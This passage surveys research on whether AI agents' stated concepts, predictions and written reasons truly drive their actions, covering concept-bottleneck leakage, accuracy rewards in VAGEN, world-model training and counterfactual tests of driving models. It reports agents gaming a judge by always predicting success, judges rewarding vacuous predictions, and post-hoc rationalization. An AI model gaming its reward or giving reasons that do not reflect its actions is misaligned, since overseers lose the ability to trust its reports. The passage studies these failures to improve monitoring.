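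Rounding also discards uncertainty. It treats a light that is red with probability 0.55 the same as one that is certainly red, although a careful driver would not. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, 2026) compares models that keep the probabilities with models that use yes-or-no values. The yes-or-no models draw each value at random according to its probability and average the resulting predictions, which preserves some of the uncertainty. Their accuracy was slightly lower, at 67.3% against 67.5% on the birds and 38.0% against 39.3% on small photographs from 100 classes.

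### Training on labels that mean nothing

Park also uses a test that doesn't require estimating information. It shuffles the sets of concept labels among the training images and retrains the model. The labels keep their frequencies and their correlations with one another, but a picture of a trout may now be labeled "has wheels". A model that can use its concepts only for what the labels mean should do no better than chance. If it does better, information about the class is reaching the output by some other path.

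On the 100-class photographs, where chance is 1%, the model with yes-or-no concepts scored 1.0%, and so did Park's own model, which lets one correction update related concepts. A third design, which treats the concepts as correlated random quantities, scored 5.0%. A label-free model, which scores each concept by how well the picture matches a phrase, scored 65.3%. It had scored 64.8% with the proper labels. Its accuracy therefore did not depend on the concepts having the right names, and an explanation such as "it has wheels, so it is a truck" would have been worthless.

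Park's second test replaces the predicted concepts with the true ones. Accuracy rose from 62.0% to 75.1% for the yes-or-no model and fell sharply for the label-free one, so the two tests agree. The shuffled-label test is limited because it examines a retrained copy. It shows how much a design can leak when the labels are useless, and a model trained on good labels may leak less.

### Right action, wrong concept

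Rounding limits how much information a concept can carry, but it does not determine what the concept means. In *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) study systems in which a network detects concepts and a human-written rule turns them into an output. The training data usually has labels only for the outputs, not for the concepts. A reasoning shortcut is a set of concepts that fits the training outputs as well as possible but does not match the true concepts.

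One example is a car with the rule "if there is a pedestrian or a red light, stop". A network that classifies pedestrians as red lights still stops the car whenever it should. But if engineers reuse the network's concepts in an ambulance that may ignore red lights in an emergency, the ambulance can drive at a pedestrian because it classifies the pedestrian as a red light.

Marconato and colleagues give a formula for counting such shortcuts. With two concepts, pedestrian and red light, a scene can be in four states, three of which call for a stop. The network must label the "go" state correctly, but it can label each "stop" state as any of the three and still choose the right action. That allows 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 labellings, only one of which is correct. More data of the same kind cannot help, because all 27 produce the right action in every possible scene. Training on the ambulance's rule as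 well, under which only pedestrians require a stop, leaves four labellings, all of which identify pedestrians correctly. If the network has to detect each concept independently of the other, only the correct labelling remains.

Experiments support this. When networks learned to add two handwritten digits from the sums alone, between 83% and 100% of the well-trained ones learned a shortcut, even though the training data covered every pair of digits. Making the network read each digit separately reduced that share to zero. But this did not prevent shortcuts when the training data left out most pairs. One system then scored 99.3 out of 100 on the sums and 0.2 on the digits. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) attributes the problem to symmetries in the rules, such as two digits that can be swapped without breaking any constraint.

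On real driving scenes with 21 concepts, a system trained only on the correct actions scored 71.4 on actions and 39.4 on concepts. Adding concept labels raised the concept score to 60.5 and lowered the action score to 68.2. The labels did not help with left turns, because annotators had often marked the relevant concepts as absent when they were present.

A shortcut is easier to catch than a leak if someone has ground-truth data for the concepts. Anyone who compares "red light" with the camera image can see that the network applies the label to pedestrians, but the same comparison doesn't reveal the leak in the score of 0.91.

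### The dispute over benign leakage

Most researchers treat leakage as a defect. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that designers should control leakage rather than eliminate it, because real lists of concepts are almost always incomplete. According to the paper, a model without leakage must therefore lose accuracy, and users will not accept a large loss.

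He calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. Write $R$ for the part of the representation that holds the extra information, and $\bar{C}_i$ for the part that changes when someone corrects concept $i$. Sufficiency requires that $R$ contain whatever the image reveals about the output beyond the concepts:

$$I(Y; R \mid C) \approx I(Y; X \mid C)$$

Localisation requires the useful information about concept $i$ to be in $\bar{C}_i$, where a correction will reach it. An additional loss encourages this by penalising the model's errors after every named concept has been set to its true value, so the final layer learns to use corrected concepts together with the extra information.

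His main example is a bird classifier with 22 named concepts and 500 unlabelled units. It identified 73.3% of the birds, against 47.6% for a strict model with the same 22 concepts, and predicted the concepts about equally well. It also improved when people corrected it. For each species, he compared the five most heavily weighted inputs in the two models, and on average 4.3 of the five were the same. The average was 4.5 for two strict models trained from different random starts, and 2.0 when the classifier was trained without the extra loss and compared with the strict model.

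These results refute the claim that leakage always ruins corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga's argument about interpretability is weaker. In a strict model, an incomplete list of concepts may not determine the correct species, but it does determine the species the model will choose. He confuses the two when he says that an incomplete list prevents even a strict model from fully explaining its predictions. In his own bird classifier, the 22 concepts do not determine the model's choice. He also asks under which definition a leaky model would be less interpretable. Under the definition in *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025), an output is interpretable given a set of concepts if, once the concepts are known, the input adds no further information about the output. The bird classifier fails this condition for its named concepts.

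A further result in October 2026, which Espinosa Zarlenga co-authored, weakened the defence. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) proves that a model can satisfy localisation exactly, and sufficiency as closely as one likes, while correcting its concepts increases the expected error by any amount. This is partly because information measures reflect how often a mistake occurs but not how serious it is, so a very rare mistake can barely affect them and still greatly increase the expected error.

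Correcting a concept can do harm because the final layer has adapted to the concepts' usual mistakes. For example, a self-driving car's value for "metres to the nearest obstacle" might be two metres too low at night, and an unlabelled unit might make up for it by adding two metres in the dark. If a person corrected the distance, the unit would still add two metres, and the car would brake too late.

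The extra loss trains the model for the case in which someone has corrected every concept, but a person shown 50 concepts will correct only a few. Verghese and colleagues trained bird classifiers on 80 different lists of 50 concepts and corrected the concepts one at a time, in 512 random orders. With the extra loss, correcting all 50 helped on average, but in 91.2% of the correction sequences the model at some point did worse than with no corrections. Adding a second loss, which penalises each individual correction that makes the output worse, cut this to 51.4% and left accuracy at about 78%. Most of the setbacks were small, and the second loss reduced the average worst setback by a further 93%. Corrections did more harm when the lists were less complete, which is when the defence recommends leakage.

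### When a leak matters to a checker

A claim can still be checked against the world when its score leaks extra information. If the light is red and two different scores both mean red, the claim is accurate in either case. The leak becomes a problem when a checker uses the claims to judge the action. A monitor that approves a plan because every listed claim is true may approve two plans with identical lists but different actions, and nothing on the lists explains the difference. Engineers can test for this by collecting frames on which all the claims match and comparing the planned trajectories. If the trajectories differ, information not stated in the claims is affecting the car.

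Leakage preserves accuracy without causing problems when nobody assumes the named concepts fully explain the decision, the model has trained on the kinds of correction people will make, and someone can check the output directly before relying on it. For example, a birdwatcher can check a suggested species against a field guide. But a monitor that has to approve a braking manoeuvre in advance cannot wait for the outcome, so it needs either a strict bottleneck or a separate check on the trajectory.

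In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) counted 123 papers on these models since 2020 and found that 72 used the bird photographs. In their assessment, correcting a concept in that data set has no clear practical stake.

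## How are agents trained to describe and predict correctly?

A concept bottleneck can state only the concepts its designers listed, while an agent that writes sentences can go beyond such a list and also predict what its actions will do. But ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an agent only for finishing its task, so it gets the same reward for a good action whether the sentence before it was true or false. To train the agent to write true sentences, trainers have to compare its sentences with ground-truth data and reward the ones that match.

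*VAGEN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained a vision-language model to describe and predict correctly. The model has three billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The agent sees pictures of its surroundings and, at each turn, writes an observation, some reasoning, a prediction and then an action. The observation is a state claim and the prediction is a predicted consequence, so a program with access to the true state of the game can test both.

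### One turn of Sokoban

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto marked squares and cannot pull them. The version in these experiments has one box on a six-by-six grid, and the agent gets three turns of up to three moves each. Suppose that late in a game the player, the box and the target are in the same column, with the player in row 1, the box in row 3 and the target in row 4. The example that the researchers put in the agent's instructions fits this position:

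| Part of the output | Content | Ground data |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | "The box is below the player and the target is below the box" | Positions before the moves |
| Reasoning | Go down, then push the box down to the target | None |
| Prediction | The player will be above the box, and the box will be on the target | Positions after the moves |
| Action | Down, Down | The rules of the game |

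The first move takes the player to row 2. The second takes it to row 3 and pushes the box onto the target. Under the published reward scheme, this turn earns 0.5 for using the format, 0.5 for the true observation, 0.5 for the true prediction, 1 for placing the box and 10 for solving the puzzle. The scheme does not score the reasoning, so an assumption that appears only there goes unchecked.

A sample reply printed with the same instructions shows how a prediction can fail. It places the box to the right of the player and the target to the left of the box, predicts that the player will push the box to the target, and chooses Up, Down, Left. The player has to stand to the right of a box to push it left. None of the three moves goes right, so if the observation is correct, the box will not move. The observation could then earn its reward while the prediction failed, and a trainer could tell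 that the agent has trouble predicting the results of its moves rather than observing where things are.

Write $s_t$ for the true state at turn $t$, $\hat{s}_t$ for the state the agent describes, and $m$ for a score between 0 and 1 for how well they match. The reward for accuracy is

$$r_t^{\text{accuracy}} = 0.5\,m(\hat{s}_t, s_t) + 0.5\,m(\hat{s}_{t+1}, s_{t+1})$$

Scoring each turn this way is a form of process supervision, which gives feedback on intermediate steps as well as the result. Wang, Zhang and colleagues first tried to compute $m$ with a model that measures how well a text fits an image, but that model was not sensitive enough to spatial detail. They then gave a small language model the game's true positions, written as sentences, and had it judge the agent's text.

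The criteria for a match vary by task. For Sokoban, the judge checks only the directions between player, box and target, and one correct direction can be enough. For a robot arm, coordinates may be off by up to 10 millimetres. When the agent is looking for an object in a house, the judge is instructed to assess whether the description "would lead to correct navigation". This criterion measures usefulness as much as truth, so a high score is weaker evidence that the agent describes the house correctly.

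### What the format contributes

Before rewarding accuracy, the researchers tested whether the format alone helps. They trained the same model with five formats, rewarding it for following the format and doing the task, whether or not its claims were true. The tasks were Sokoban, crossing a frozen lake without falling into a hole, finding objects in a simulated house, moving objects with a robot arm, and writing code that reproduces a picture. The scores are success rates, except for the picture task, where they measure similarity to the target.

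| What the agent writes | Sokoban | Frozen lake | House | Robot arm | Picture | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action only | 0.57 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.76 | 0.28 |
| Free reasoning | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| State claim | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.00 | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| Prediction | 0.41 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| State claim and prediction | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
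| Both, with accuracy reward and finer credit | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.82 |

The model averaged 0.21 before training. Most of the improvement comes from letting it write anything at all, though this made no difference in Sokoban. Asking for both kinds of claim adds 0.09 to the average for free reasoning, and more than half of this comes from the robot arm. The arm scores move in steps of one eighth, which suggests that each of the four arm tasks had only about eight test cases. The paper gives no error ranges. The agent that wrote only state claims failed every arm task, although free reasoning solved many of them. This is probably because the format left no natural place to work out coordinates, or because the training run failed, rather than because describing the scene makes an agent worse at moving a cube.

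The table suggests that a format with places to describe the present and predict the future helps a small model on some tasks without hurting its performance on the others. It does not show that the model's claims were true, because the training in the first five rows did not reward true claims.

### Separating accuracy from credit

The last row adds two things at once. One is the accuracy reward. The other is a change in credit assignment, the way a training algorithm decides which parts of a long output deserve praise or blame. The standard method adds up the rewards at the end of the game and passes the total backwards, token by token, so a true observation in turn one gets little credit of its own. Wang, Zhang and colleagues first compute an advantage for each turn, a measure of how much better the turn went than expected:

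$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V_{t+1} - V_t, \qquad A_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda A_{t+1}$$

Here $r_t$ is the total reward from turn $t$, $V_t$ is a second network's estimate of the reward still to come, and $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ control the weight given to later turns. The algorithm then passes $A_t$ back through the tokens of that turn.

Together, the accuracy reward and finer credit assignment raised the average score from 0.76 to 0.82. The paper compares their separate effects only through training curves. The accuracy reward alone consistently improved on the baseline. Finer credit assignment alone sometimes helped a great deal, but it could make training unstable where the rewards within a game were sparse or inaccurate. Training with both was the most stable. Without test scores for each, we can't tell how much of the 0.06 gain came from the accuracy reward. Finer credit assignment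 can also help when agents reason freely, without being required to make claims. In that setting, it raised the score on one task from 0.39 to 0.62 and left another at 0.43. The picture task has no changing world to predict, so the researchers used only finer credit assignment there, and the score rose by 0.01.

The benefit also varies with the model. In Sokoban, the two changes raised the three-billion-parameter model from 0.61 to 0.79 and a seven-billion-parameter model of the same family from 0.63 to 0.92. A two-billion-parameter model of another family improved only from 0.36 to 0.39.

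### Prose or coordinates

A program can check a list of coordinates more easily than a sentence. To compare the effects of different formats, the researchers trained agents to write their claims as prose, as a structured list of positions, or as a grid of symbols like a typed map.

| Task | Prose | Structured | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.49 |
| Frozen lake | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.49 |
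| Robot arm | 0.91 | 0.94 | not tested |

In Sokoban, the most checkable format cut success by more than half. The researchers suggest that the model's coordinates are noisy because it cannot reliably read exact positions from a picture. In the robot arm task, the instructions already listed the objects' coordinates, and the structured format did slightly better than prose. A designer who wants precise claims therefore needs to give the model precise perception. Otherwise, it is better to let the agent write prose and have another program translate it.

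### Sentences that please the judge

In the frozen lake task, where a gift marks the goal, some agents learned to write "The player will be at the position of the gift" in many situations. This prediction was false in one late example, where the turn ended with the gift above and to the right of the player. But under the judge's instructions, a prediction is automatically correct if the player has reached the goal. An agent that always predicts success is therefore marked correct whenever it succeeds, so the reward for accurate prediction becomes a second reward for doing the task.

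The finer credit assignment made this behaviour more pronounced because it more effectively reinforces whatever earns reward, including exploiting flaws in the judge. The paper reports that late in training the agents' sentences also became short and formulaic, with or without the accuracy reward. Formulaic language is harmless if the words that matter still change with the scene, for example if an agent repeats "The player is below the box" only when that is true.

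Wang, Zhang and colleagues changed the reward in two ways to counter the gaming. First, they limited the language model to converting the agent's prose into a structured list, which ordinary code compares with the truth using an F1 score. This score is high only if the agent's statements are mostly right and cover most of what is true, so both false and vague claims lower it. Second, they added a penalty of 0.1 for any sentence that is among the agent's most frequent and scores below 0.7, so the agent can still repeat correct sentences.

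Even a judge model much larger than the agent can reward an uninformative prediction. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) gives an example from a text game set in a household. Before walking to a countertop, an agent with 7 billion parameters predicted that the next observation "will describe the contents of countertop 1" or mention anything special about it, which would be true of any countertop. A judge with 235 billion parameters gave the prediction full marks, despite instructions to reward only genuine understanding.

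### Learning to predict before learning to act

That paper replaces the judge with an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The agent reads the history and a proposed action, reasons, and predicts the next observation. It earns a reward of 1 if the list for its prediction is within a set distance of the list for what the environment returned, and 0 otherwise. Generic descriptions pass if this threshold is too loose, and the agent has to guess the exact wording if it is too strict.

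Unlike VAGEN, this method trains prediction in a separate stage, before the agent receives any reward for success. The training data are steps from the model's earlier attempts at the tasks. A second model, trained on a tenth of these steps, identifies those that are easy to predict, and the researchers discard 90% of them.

| Training | Household game, success | Customer service, success |
|---|---|---|
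| None | 13.0% | 31.9% |
| Same data, reward for format only | 15.1% | 32.2% |
| Imitating the exact next observation | 2.8% | 27.9% |
| Prediction, scored by a model judge (yes or no) | 14.5% | 31.3% |
| Prediction, scored by distance | 32.6% | 38.8% |
| Task reward only | 81.0% | 38.0% |
| Prediction by distance, then task reward | 87.9% | 43.7% |

This is better evidence than VAGEN's that correct prediction helps. The scores in the second row, which controls for exposure to the data and for tidier output, barely change. The agents had learned something about their environment and used it. After the prediction stage, the share of invalid tool calls in the customer service tasks fell from 24.9% to 8.8%. But in the household game, 43.2% of the untrained model's own actions were invalid, and training on those steps without discarding the easy ones reduced success to 2.9%. The weaker model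 also had trouble using what it learned to make better decisions on the harder customer service tasks.

A measure of distance in meaning can still miss the error that matters. In one example, the agent has to find a knife and put it on a side table. It predicts that a countertop will hold a knife, a spoon, a bowl, a bottle and a fork. The countertop actually has a fork, a spoon, wine bottles and two butter knives, which the game doesn't count as knives. The prediction is mostly right, but it is wrong about the knife, the one object the agent needs.

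To find out how often this happens, the researchers hired two people to rate 400 predictions without knowing whether each one came from a trained or an untrained model. The raters accepted a prediction only if it captured everything critical to the task.

| Correct predictions | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Household game, by the training reward | 16.8% | 76.2% |
| Household game, by human raters | 11.0% | 67.0% |
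| Customer service, by the training reward | 18.9% | 73.8% |
| Customer service, by human raters | 13.0% | 61.0% |

After training, the raters scored the predictions 9 and 13 points lower than the reward did, so some rewarded predictions missed something important. But most of the improvement remained on a test that the agent had never trained on. The frozen lake agents have had no comparable check, and any team that rewards accuracy should run one.

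### Rewarding predictions only when the task succeeds

VAGEN adds the reward for accuracy to the reward for the task. An agent can lose a game of Sokoban and still collect up to 1.5 points a turn for well-formed, true claims, or 4.5 over three turns. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Role-Agent*, multiply instead:

$$R_t = R_{\text{task}}\,(1 + R_{\text{prediction}})$$

After each action, the agent predicts the next few states as text, and $R_{\text{prediction}}$ measures how closely that text matches what happened. A failed run has a task reward of zero, so its predictions add no reward. A successful run receives more reward if the agent foresaw what its actions would do, and less if it seems to have succeeded by luck.

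With a model of 1.5 billion parameters, the full system solved 90.9% of tasks in the household game and 71.9% in a simulated web shop. Without the reward for prediction, it solved 88.0% and 68.3%. The system also selects training tasks that resemble its past failures, and removing that part lowered success slightly more. Success in the household game fell to 75.6% when the agent had to predict up to ten steps ahead, a fifth of the longest allowed run. The researchers suspect that the long predictions crowded out planning, and that predicting so far ahead encouraged guesswork and reward hacking.

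Multiplying the prediction bonus by task success stops an agent from being rewarded for plausible predictions alone, but it also discourages warnings. If the car at the crosswalk has a 10% chance of stopping in time and predicts that it will stop, it gets the bonus one time in ten. If it correctly predicts that it will not stop, it gets nothing, because the task has failed. Predicting success therefore always has the higher expected reward. If a bonus of the same size were added instead of multiplied, predicting failure would earn it nine times in ten. Role-Agent predicts the next screen of text rather than success itself, so the bias may be small there. In a braking system, it would discourage the predictions of failure that a monitor needs.

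### Does the robot have to keep writing?

Robots can learn to write claims without reinforcement learning. In *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Zawalski, Chen and colleagues (2024) used models to annotate each step in recordings of robot arms with a plan, the current subtask, the direction of movement, the position of the gripper and boxes around the visible objects. They then trained a separate vision-language-action model to write these annotations before each action. Its success rate on tasks unlike those in its training data rose by 28 percentage points, without new recordings of robots. People could also improve its behaviour by correcting the written reasoning.

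The gripper positions and object boxes are good state claims because anyone can check them by laying them over the camera image. But the robot learned to produce them by imitating another model's annotations, and nothing in training compared its text with an independent record. If the annotating model put a box around the wrong cup, the robot learned to do the same.

The text is also slow to produce, so Chen, Belkhale and colleagues (2025) studied why it helps in *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning*. They found that learning to write the reasoning improves the network's internal representations, and that attending to the reasoning helps the network use those representations to choose actions. They then designed lighter training methods, in which a robot learns from the reasoning annotations but later acts without writing. These robots clearly outperformed ones that had never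 learned to reason, and ran about three times as fast as robots that write out their reasoning.

Much of the gain therefore remains when agents stop stating claims. The prediction training described above supports this, because those agents also improved at tasks that didn't require predicting the next observation. This helps performance but complicates oversight. A robot can become more skilled by learning to describe the world and still not rely on the description it writes today, so a higher success rate is not evidence that its descriptions are faithful. A company that needs fast reactions also has a reason to keep the training but stop generating the descriptions.

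### Why the outcome must be learned with the policy

Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) prove in *What Did You Think Would Happen?* that, for standard reinforcement learning, there is no general way to reconstruct what an agent expected to happen if it didn't record this during training. Many agents learn a value $Q(s,a)$, the total future reward they can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$, with later rewards counting for less. They store only this total, not the expected events that contribute to it.

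Suppose a delivery robot presses a lift button and the lift takes it to the third floor, where it delivers a parcel for a reward of 10. If each step of delay multiplies rewards by 0.9, pressing the button has a value of 9. The value would also be 9 if the lift had taken the robot to the fifth floor for the same reward, so someone who examines the trained values cannot tell which floor the robot was heading for.

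Their remedy is to learn a second table alongside the first. For each state and action, $H(s,a)$ records how often the agent expects to visit every other state and action afterwards, with later visits counting for less. The two tables learn from the same experience by the same rule:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma\,Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

$$H(s,a) \leftarrow H(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,\mathbf{1}_{s,a} + \gamma\,H(s',a') - H(s,a)\,\big]$$

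Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate, $s'$ and $a'$ are the next state and action, and $\mathbf{1}_{s,a}$ is a table with a 1 at the current state and action and 0 everywhere else. Because the rules match, multiplying each expected visit in $H$ by its reward and summing gives $Q$. For the robot, $H$ has 0.9 at "deliver on the third floor" and the reward is 10, so $Q$ is 9. The researchers demonstrated the method on small problems such as blackjack and driving a taxi around a grid.

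This does not contradict the theorem of Richens and colleagues, who recovered a world model from an agent's choices alone. Their agents could pursue many goals, and each new goal revealed a little more about what the agent had learned. The delivery robot has a single reward, so its choices show only which actions it values.

One could also run the robot in a simulator, but that would show what will happen, which may differ from what training led the robot to expect. After an accident, the investigator wants to know about the difference. $H$ records the expectation but is not part of the decision. The robot picks actions from $Q$, so changing $H$'s prediction to "fifth floor" would leave the robot's behaviour unchanged. $H$ agrees with $Q$ because they were trained together.

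### The pull towards predictable situations

An agent rewarded for accurate predictions can improve its predictions by learning more about the world or by seeking situations that are easy to predict. For example, a self-driving car might stay behind a slow lorry because little is likely to change there in the next two seconds.

VAGEN's reward scheme shows how large the temptation to prefer easy positions could be. True claims earn up to 1 point a turn, and solving the Sokoban puzzle with its single box earns 11. Raising the share of true claims from half to all over three turns would earn an agent 1.5 more points, as much as raising its success rate by about 14 percentage points. If solving the puzzle ends the game, an agent that finishes early also loses the chance to earn more rewards for format and accuracy. Success rates still rose, so the incentive did not outweigh the reward for success.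 But the researchers did not examine whether their agents preferred easy positions among those that led to success.

Multiplying the rewards reduces the incentive to choose routes that are easier to predict over routes that are more likely to succeed, but doesn't remove it. For example, one route might succeed 80% of the time with a prediction score of 0.3, while another succeeds 60% of the time with a score of 0.9. With a task reward of 1, the expected reward under Role-Agent's formula is 0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04 for the first route and 0.6 × 1.9 = 1.14 for the second, so the agent should take the less reliable route.

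*Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* avoids the problem by training prediction in a separate stage. The agent predicts the results of steps it took earlier, so nothing it writes can change which situations come up. However, it learns only about situations that the untrained model happened to reach, and the researchers acknowledge that these may not include rare failures.

An experiment with a simulated aircraft comes closest to testing whether such a reward changes behaviour. Enriquez Fernandez and Bird (2026), in *Training Observable Control Policies to Expose Agent State Through Actions*, trained an aircraft to stay near a point on the ground. An outside observer, who knew the control policy but saw only the steering commands, had to work out the aircraft's position and velocity. One version of the aircraft earned rewards only for staying close. The other also earned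 a reward for the accuracy of the observer's estimate:

$$r = \Big[\exp\!\big(-d^2/R_0^2\big) + \exp\!\big(-e^{\mathsf T}\Sigma_e\, e/R_1^2\big)\Big]\,\Delta t$$

where $d$ is the distance to the point, $e$ is the error in the estimate, $\Sigma_e$ weights the parts of that error, $\Delta t$ is the length of a time step, and $R_0$ and $R_1$ set how quickly each reward fades. Enriquez Fernandez and Bird point out that the aircraft could do worse at its task and still earn as much in total. In the event, they found a policy that was easier to estimate and tracked the point almost as well.

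The reward changed how the aircraft flew, but not in the way that the worry about dull situations would suggest. An aircraft that circles the point steadily keeps the same bank angle, so its next command is perfectly predictable, but an observer cannot tell where on the circle it is. The aircraft has to vary its steering to make its position known. What an agent seeks out therefore depends on what the trainer asks someone to predict. The test is indirect, because an observer made the estimates and the aircraft made no predictions of its own.

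To test directly whether an accuracy reward makes agents seek predictable situations, researchers could train one agent with the reward and one without, then compare the situations they steer into at equal rates of success. If the agent with the reward favoured situations that were easy to predict, a trainer could reward only accuracy beyond what a simple forecaster achieves in the same situation. The car would then gain nothing by staying behind the lorry, because the forecaster would predict well there too.

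## Do driving models act on the reasons they write?

A driving model's written reasons might be a by-product of its training, since some robots get better by learning to write descriptions and then do well without writing any. Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) trained driving models with and without written reasoning, camera images and background text. The models still planned well without the reasoning, and even without the images, but planned worse without the background text. The researchers' reasoning-planning decoupling hypothesis, proposed in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, is that the reasoning is a "byproduct rather than a causal mediator" of the plan.

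Comparing separately trained models shows whether learning to reason improves planning, but not whether a trained model's trajectory depends on the reason it has just written. Testing that requires changing the reason, keeping everything else fixed, and checking whether the trajectory changes. Three groups did this in 2026 and reached conclusions that seem to conflict.

### How the reason reaches the trajectory

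In every model whose written reasons these groups edited, the images can also affect the trajectory without going through those reasons. The models differ in how the text reaches the planner.

AutoVLA has a fixed set of short movements, each with its own token. It writes its reasoning first and then outputs movement tokens in the same sequence, so the reasoning is part of the context for every movement.

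NVIDIA's Alpamayo models write a single sentence that gives a decision and its cause, such as nudging right because a stopped truck blocks the left of the lane. A separate part of the network, the action expert, then refines random noise into a trajectory, using the image features and the internal values that the network stored while writing the sentence.

ORION answers three rounds of questions about the scene, the important objects and what to do. In a fourth round, its language model condenses the images and all the answers into one internal vector. A separate planner turns this vector into a trajectory and never receives the words.

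In some driving models, the written reasoning cannot affect the trajectory. OmniDrive's planning component, for example, doesn't take it as input. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 171 papers, calls the core risk of descriptive reasoning "post-hoc rationalization", where the text looks like reasoning although a separate planner produced the action.

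### Editing the reason

In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) edited the reasons that four driving models wrote. They used 799 scenes from DriveLM, a collection of street scenes with written annotations, and 349 from PhysicalAI-AV, NVIDIA's collection of recorded drives.

Suppose the model writes that it will stop for a pedestrian in the crosswalk. The researchers record the trajectory it plans with this sentence. They then replace the sentence with one saying that the path is clear and the car should keep its speed, and have the model plan again from the same images. The raw effect of the edit is the average distance between matching points on the two trajectories.

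Part of that distance may come from the new wording and not from the new meaning. The researchers therefore also have the model plan with a paraphrase of its own sentence, and subtract:

$$\text{effect} = D(a_{\text{edited}}, a_{\text{own}}) - D(a_{\text{paraphrased}}, a_{\text{own}})$$

Here $D$ is the average distance between two trajectories. Some models react more strongly than others to any change, so the researchers compare how far each edit moves the trajectory with how far blanking the cameras moves it.

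Two of the edits remove the content, by deleting the text or replacing it with meaningless tokens of the same length. The other three change the decision, by negating it with a fixed template, having a language model rewrite it into a different one, or replacing it with one from another scene. The table gives each edit's effect as a percentage of the effect of blanking the cameras.

| Model and scenes | Deleted | Meaningless tokens | Negated | Rewritten | From another scene |
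|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 19.0 | 16.6 | 0.7 | 8.3 | 0.5 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 25.9 | 17.1 | 1.4 | 10.1 | 4.3 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 7.4 | 8.0 | 4.4 | −0.7 | 0.9 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 6.8 | 0.8 | 3.1 | 14.9 | 2.2 |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.2 | 3.0 | 18.3 | 19.5 | 14.5 |

Removing their text is mainly what affects AutoVLA and ORION, and most changes to its content have little effect. In Alpamayo-1.5, by contrast, deleting the sentence has almost no effect, but changing its meaning moves the trajectory noticeably. Rewriting the decisions had the largest effect, 19.46% of the camera effect, which amounts to 0.64 metres on average along the trajectory and 2.1 metres at its end.

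Manalu and colleagues conclude that the reasoning is only weakly coupled to the driving. The table supports this for AutoVLA and ORION, but for Alpamayo-1.5 the comparison with blank cameras is too demanding. Blanking the cameras removes nearly all the model's information about the road, and changing one sentence should not matter as much. A more informative comparison would be with how far the trajectory would have moved if the car had followed the new sentence. This might be a metre or two for a nudge to the left instead of the right. For a cancelled stop it would be tens of metres, since a car that could have stopped within 12 metres covers 48 in four seconds if it keeps going at 12 metres per second. The average mixes both kinds of edit. It also ignores direction, so a trajectory that moved the wrong way counts as much as one that moved the right way.

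### Left, right and the missing truck

Without editing anything, researchers can also check whether a reason describes the model's own trajectory. Manalu and colleagues took the scenes in which a model wrote that it would go left or right and checked which side its trajectory ended on.

AutoVLA's trajectory matched its text in 187 of 202 scenes on DriveLM and in 66 of 74 on PhysicalAI-AV. Alpamayo-1.5's matched in 71 of 155 and Alpamayo-R1's in 59 of 121, about the rate expected from a coin toss. The median endpoints of the "left" and "right" trajectories were 7.06 metres apart for AutoVLA on DriveLM and one centimetre apart for Alpamayo-1.5.

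AutoVLA's text therefore agrees with its trajectory, although the meaning of the text has little influence on the trajectory. A likely explanation is that both depend on the driving instruction AutoVLA receives. For example, an instruction to turn left can produce both a sentence about turning left and a trajectory that turns left.

Alpamayo's poor result may be misleading, because the test judges a trajectory by its endpoint and Alpamayo's sentences can describe a nudge, a small sideways movement around an obstacle. If the car nudges right around a truck and returns to its lane on a road that bends left, the trajectory ends on the left and the test counts a contradiction. AutoVLA's gap of seven metres suggests that its sentences were mostly about turns, which are much easier to detect from an endpoint. Measuring the car's distance from the centre of its lane as it passes the truck would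 show whether it made the nudge it described.

The researchers also erased the object that a model had cited as its reason, along with its shadow, from every camera frame and ran the model again from the start. This gave 157 usable cases for Alpamayo-1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA. The new text never treated the erased object as still present. This is encouraging for accuracy because it means that the models' claims about these objects depend on the images.

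The trajectories did not always follow the new text. In one case, Alpamayo-1.5 had planned to nudge right because of a stopped truck. After the edit, it wrote that it would nudge left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but its trajectory stayed about the same. The paper does not count such cases, so their frequency is unknown.

### Agreement without influence, and influence without agreement

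By contrast, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues at Uber called the reasoning of Alpamayo-1.5 "strongly causal" in *VLADriveBench* (2026). They tested the model alongside Alpamayo-R1 and ORION in CARLA, a driving simulator.

The researchers first measured how often the model's stated intention to speed up, hold speed or slow down was compatible with its next target speed. For ORION, the two agreed between 74% and 100% of the time, depending on the scene and the distance. For Alpamayo-1.5, agreement dropped to 13% when the model's car was 10 to 20 metres from a car blocking its lane. The researchers attribute such drops to timing, as the model's car slows to a crawl early while the text still includes an intention to slow down.

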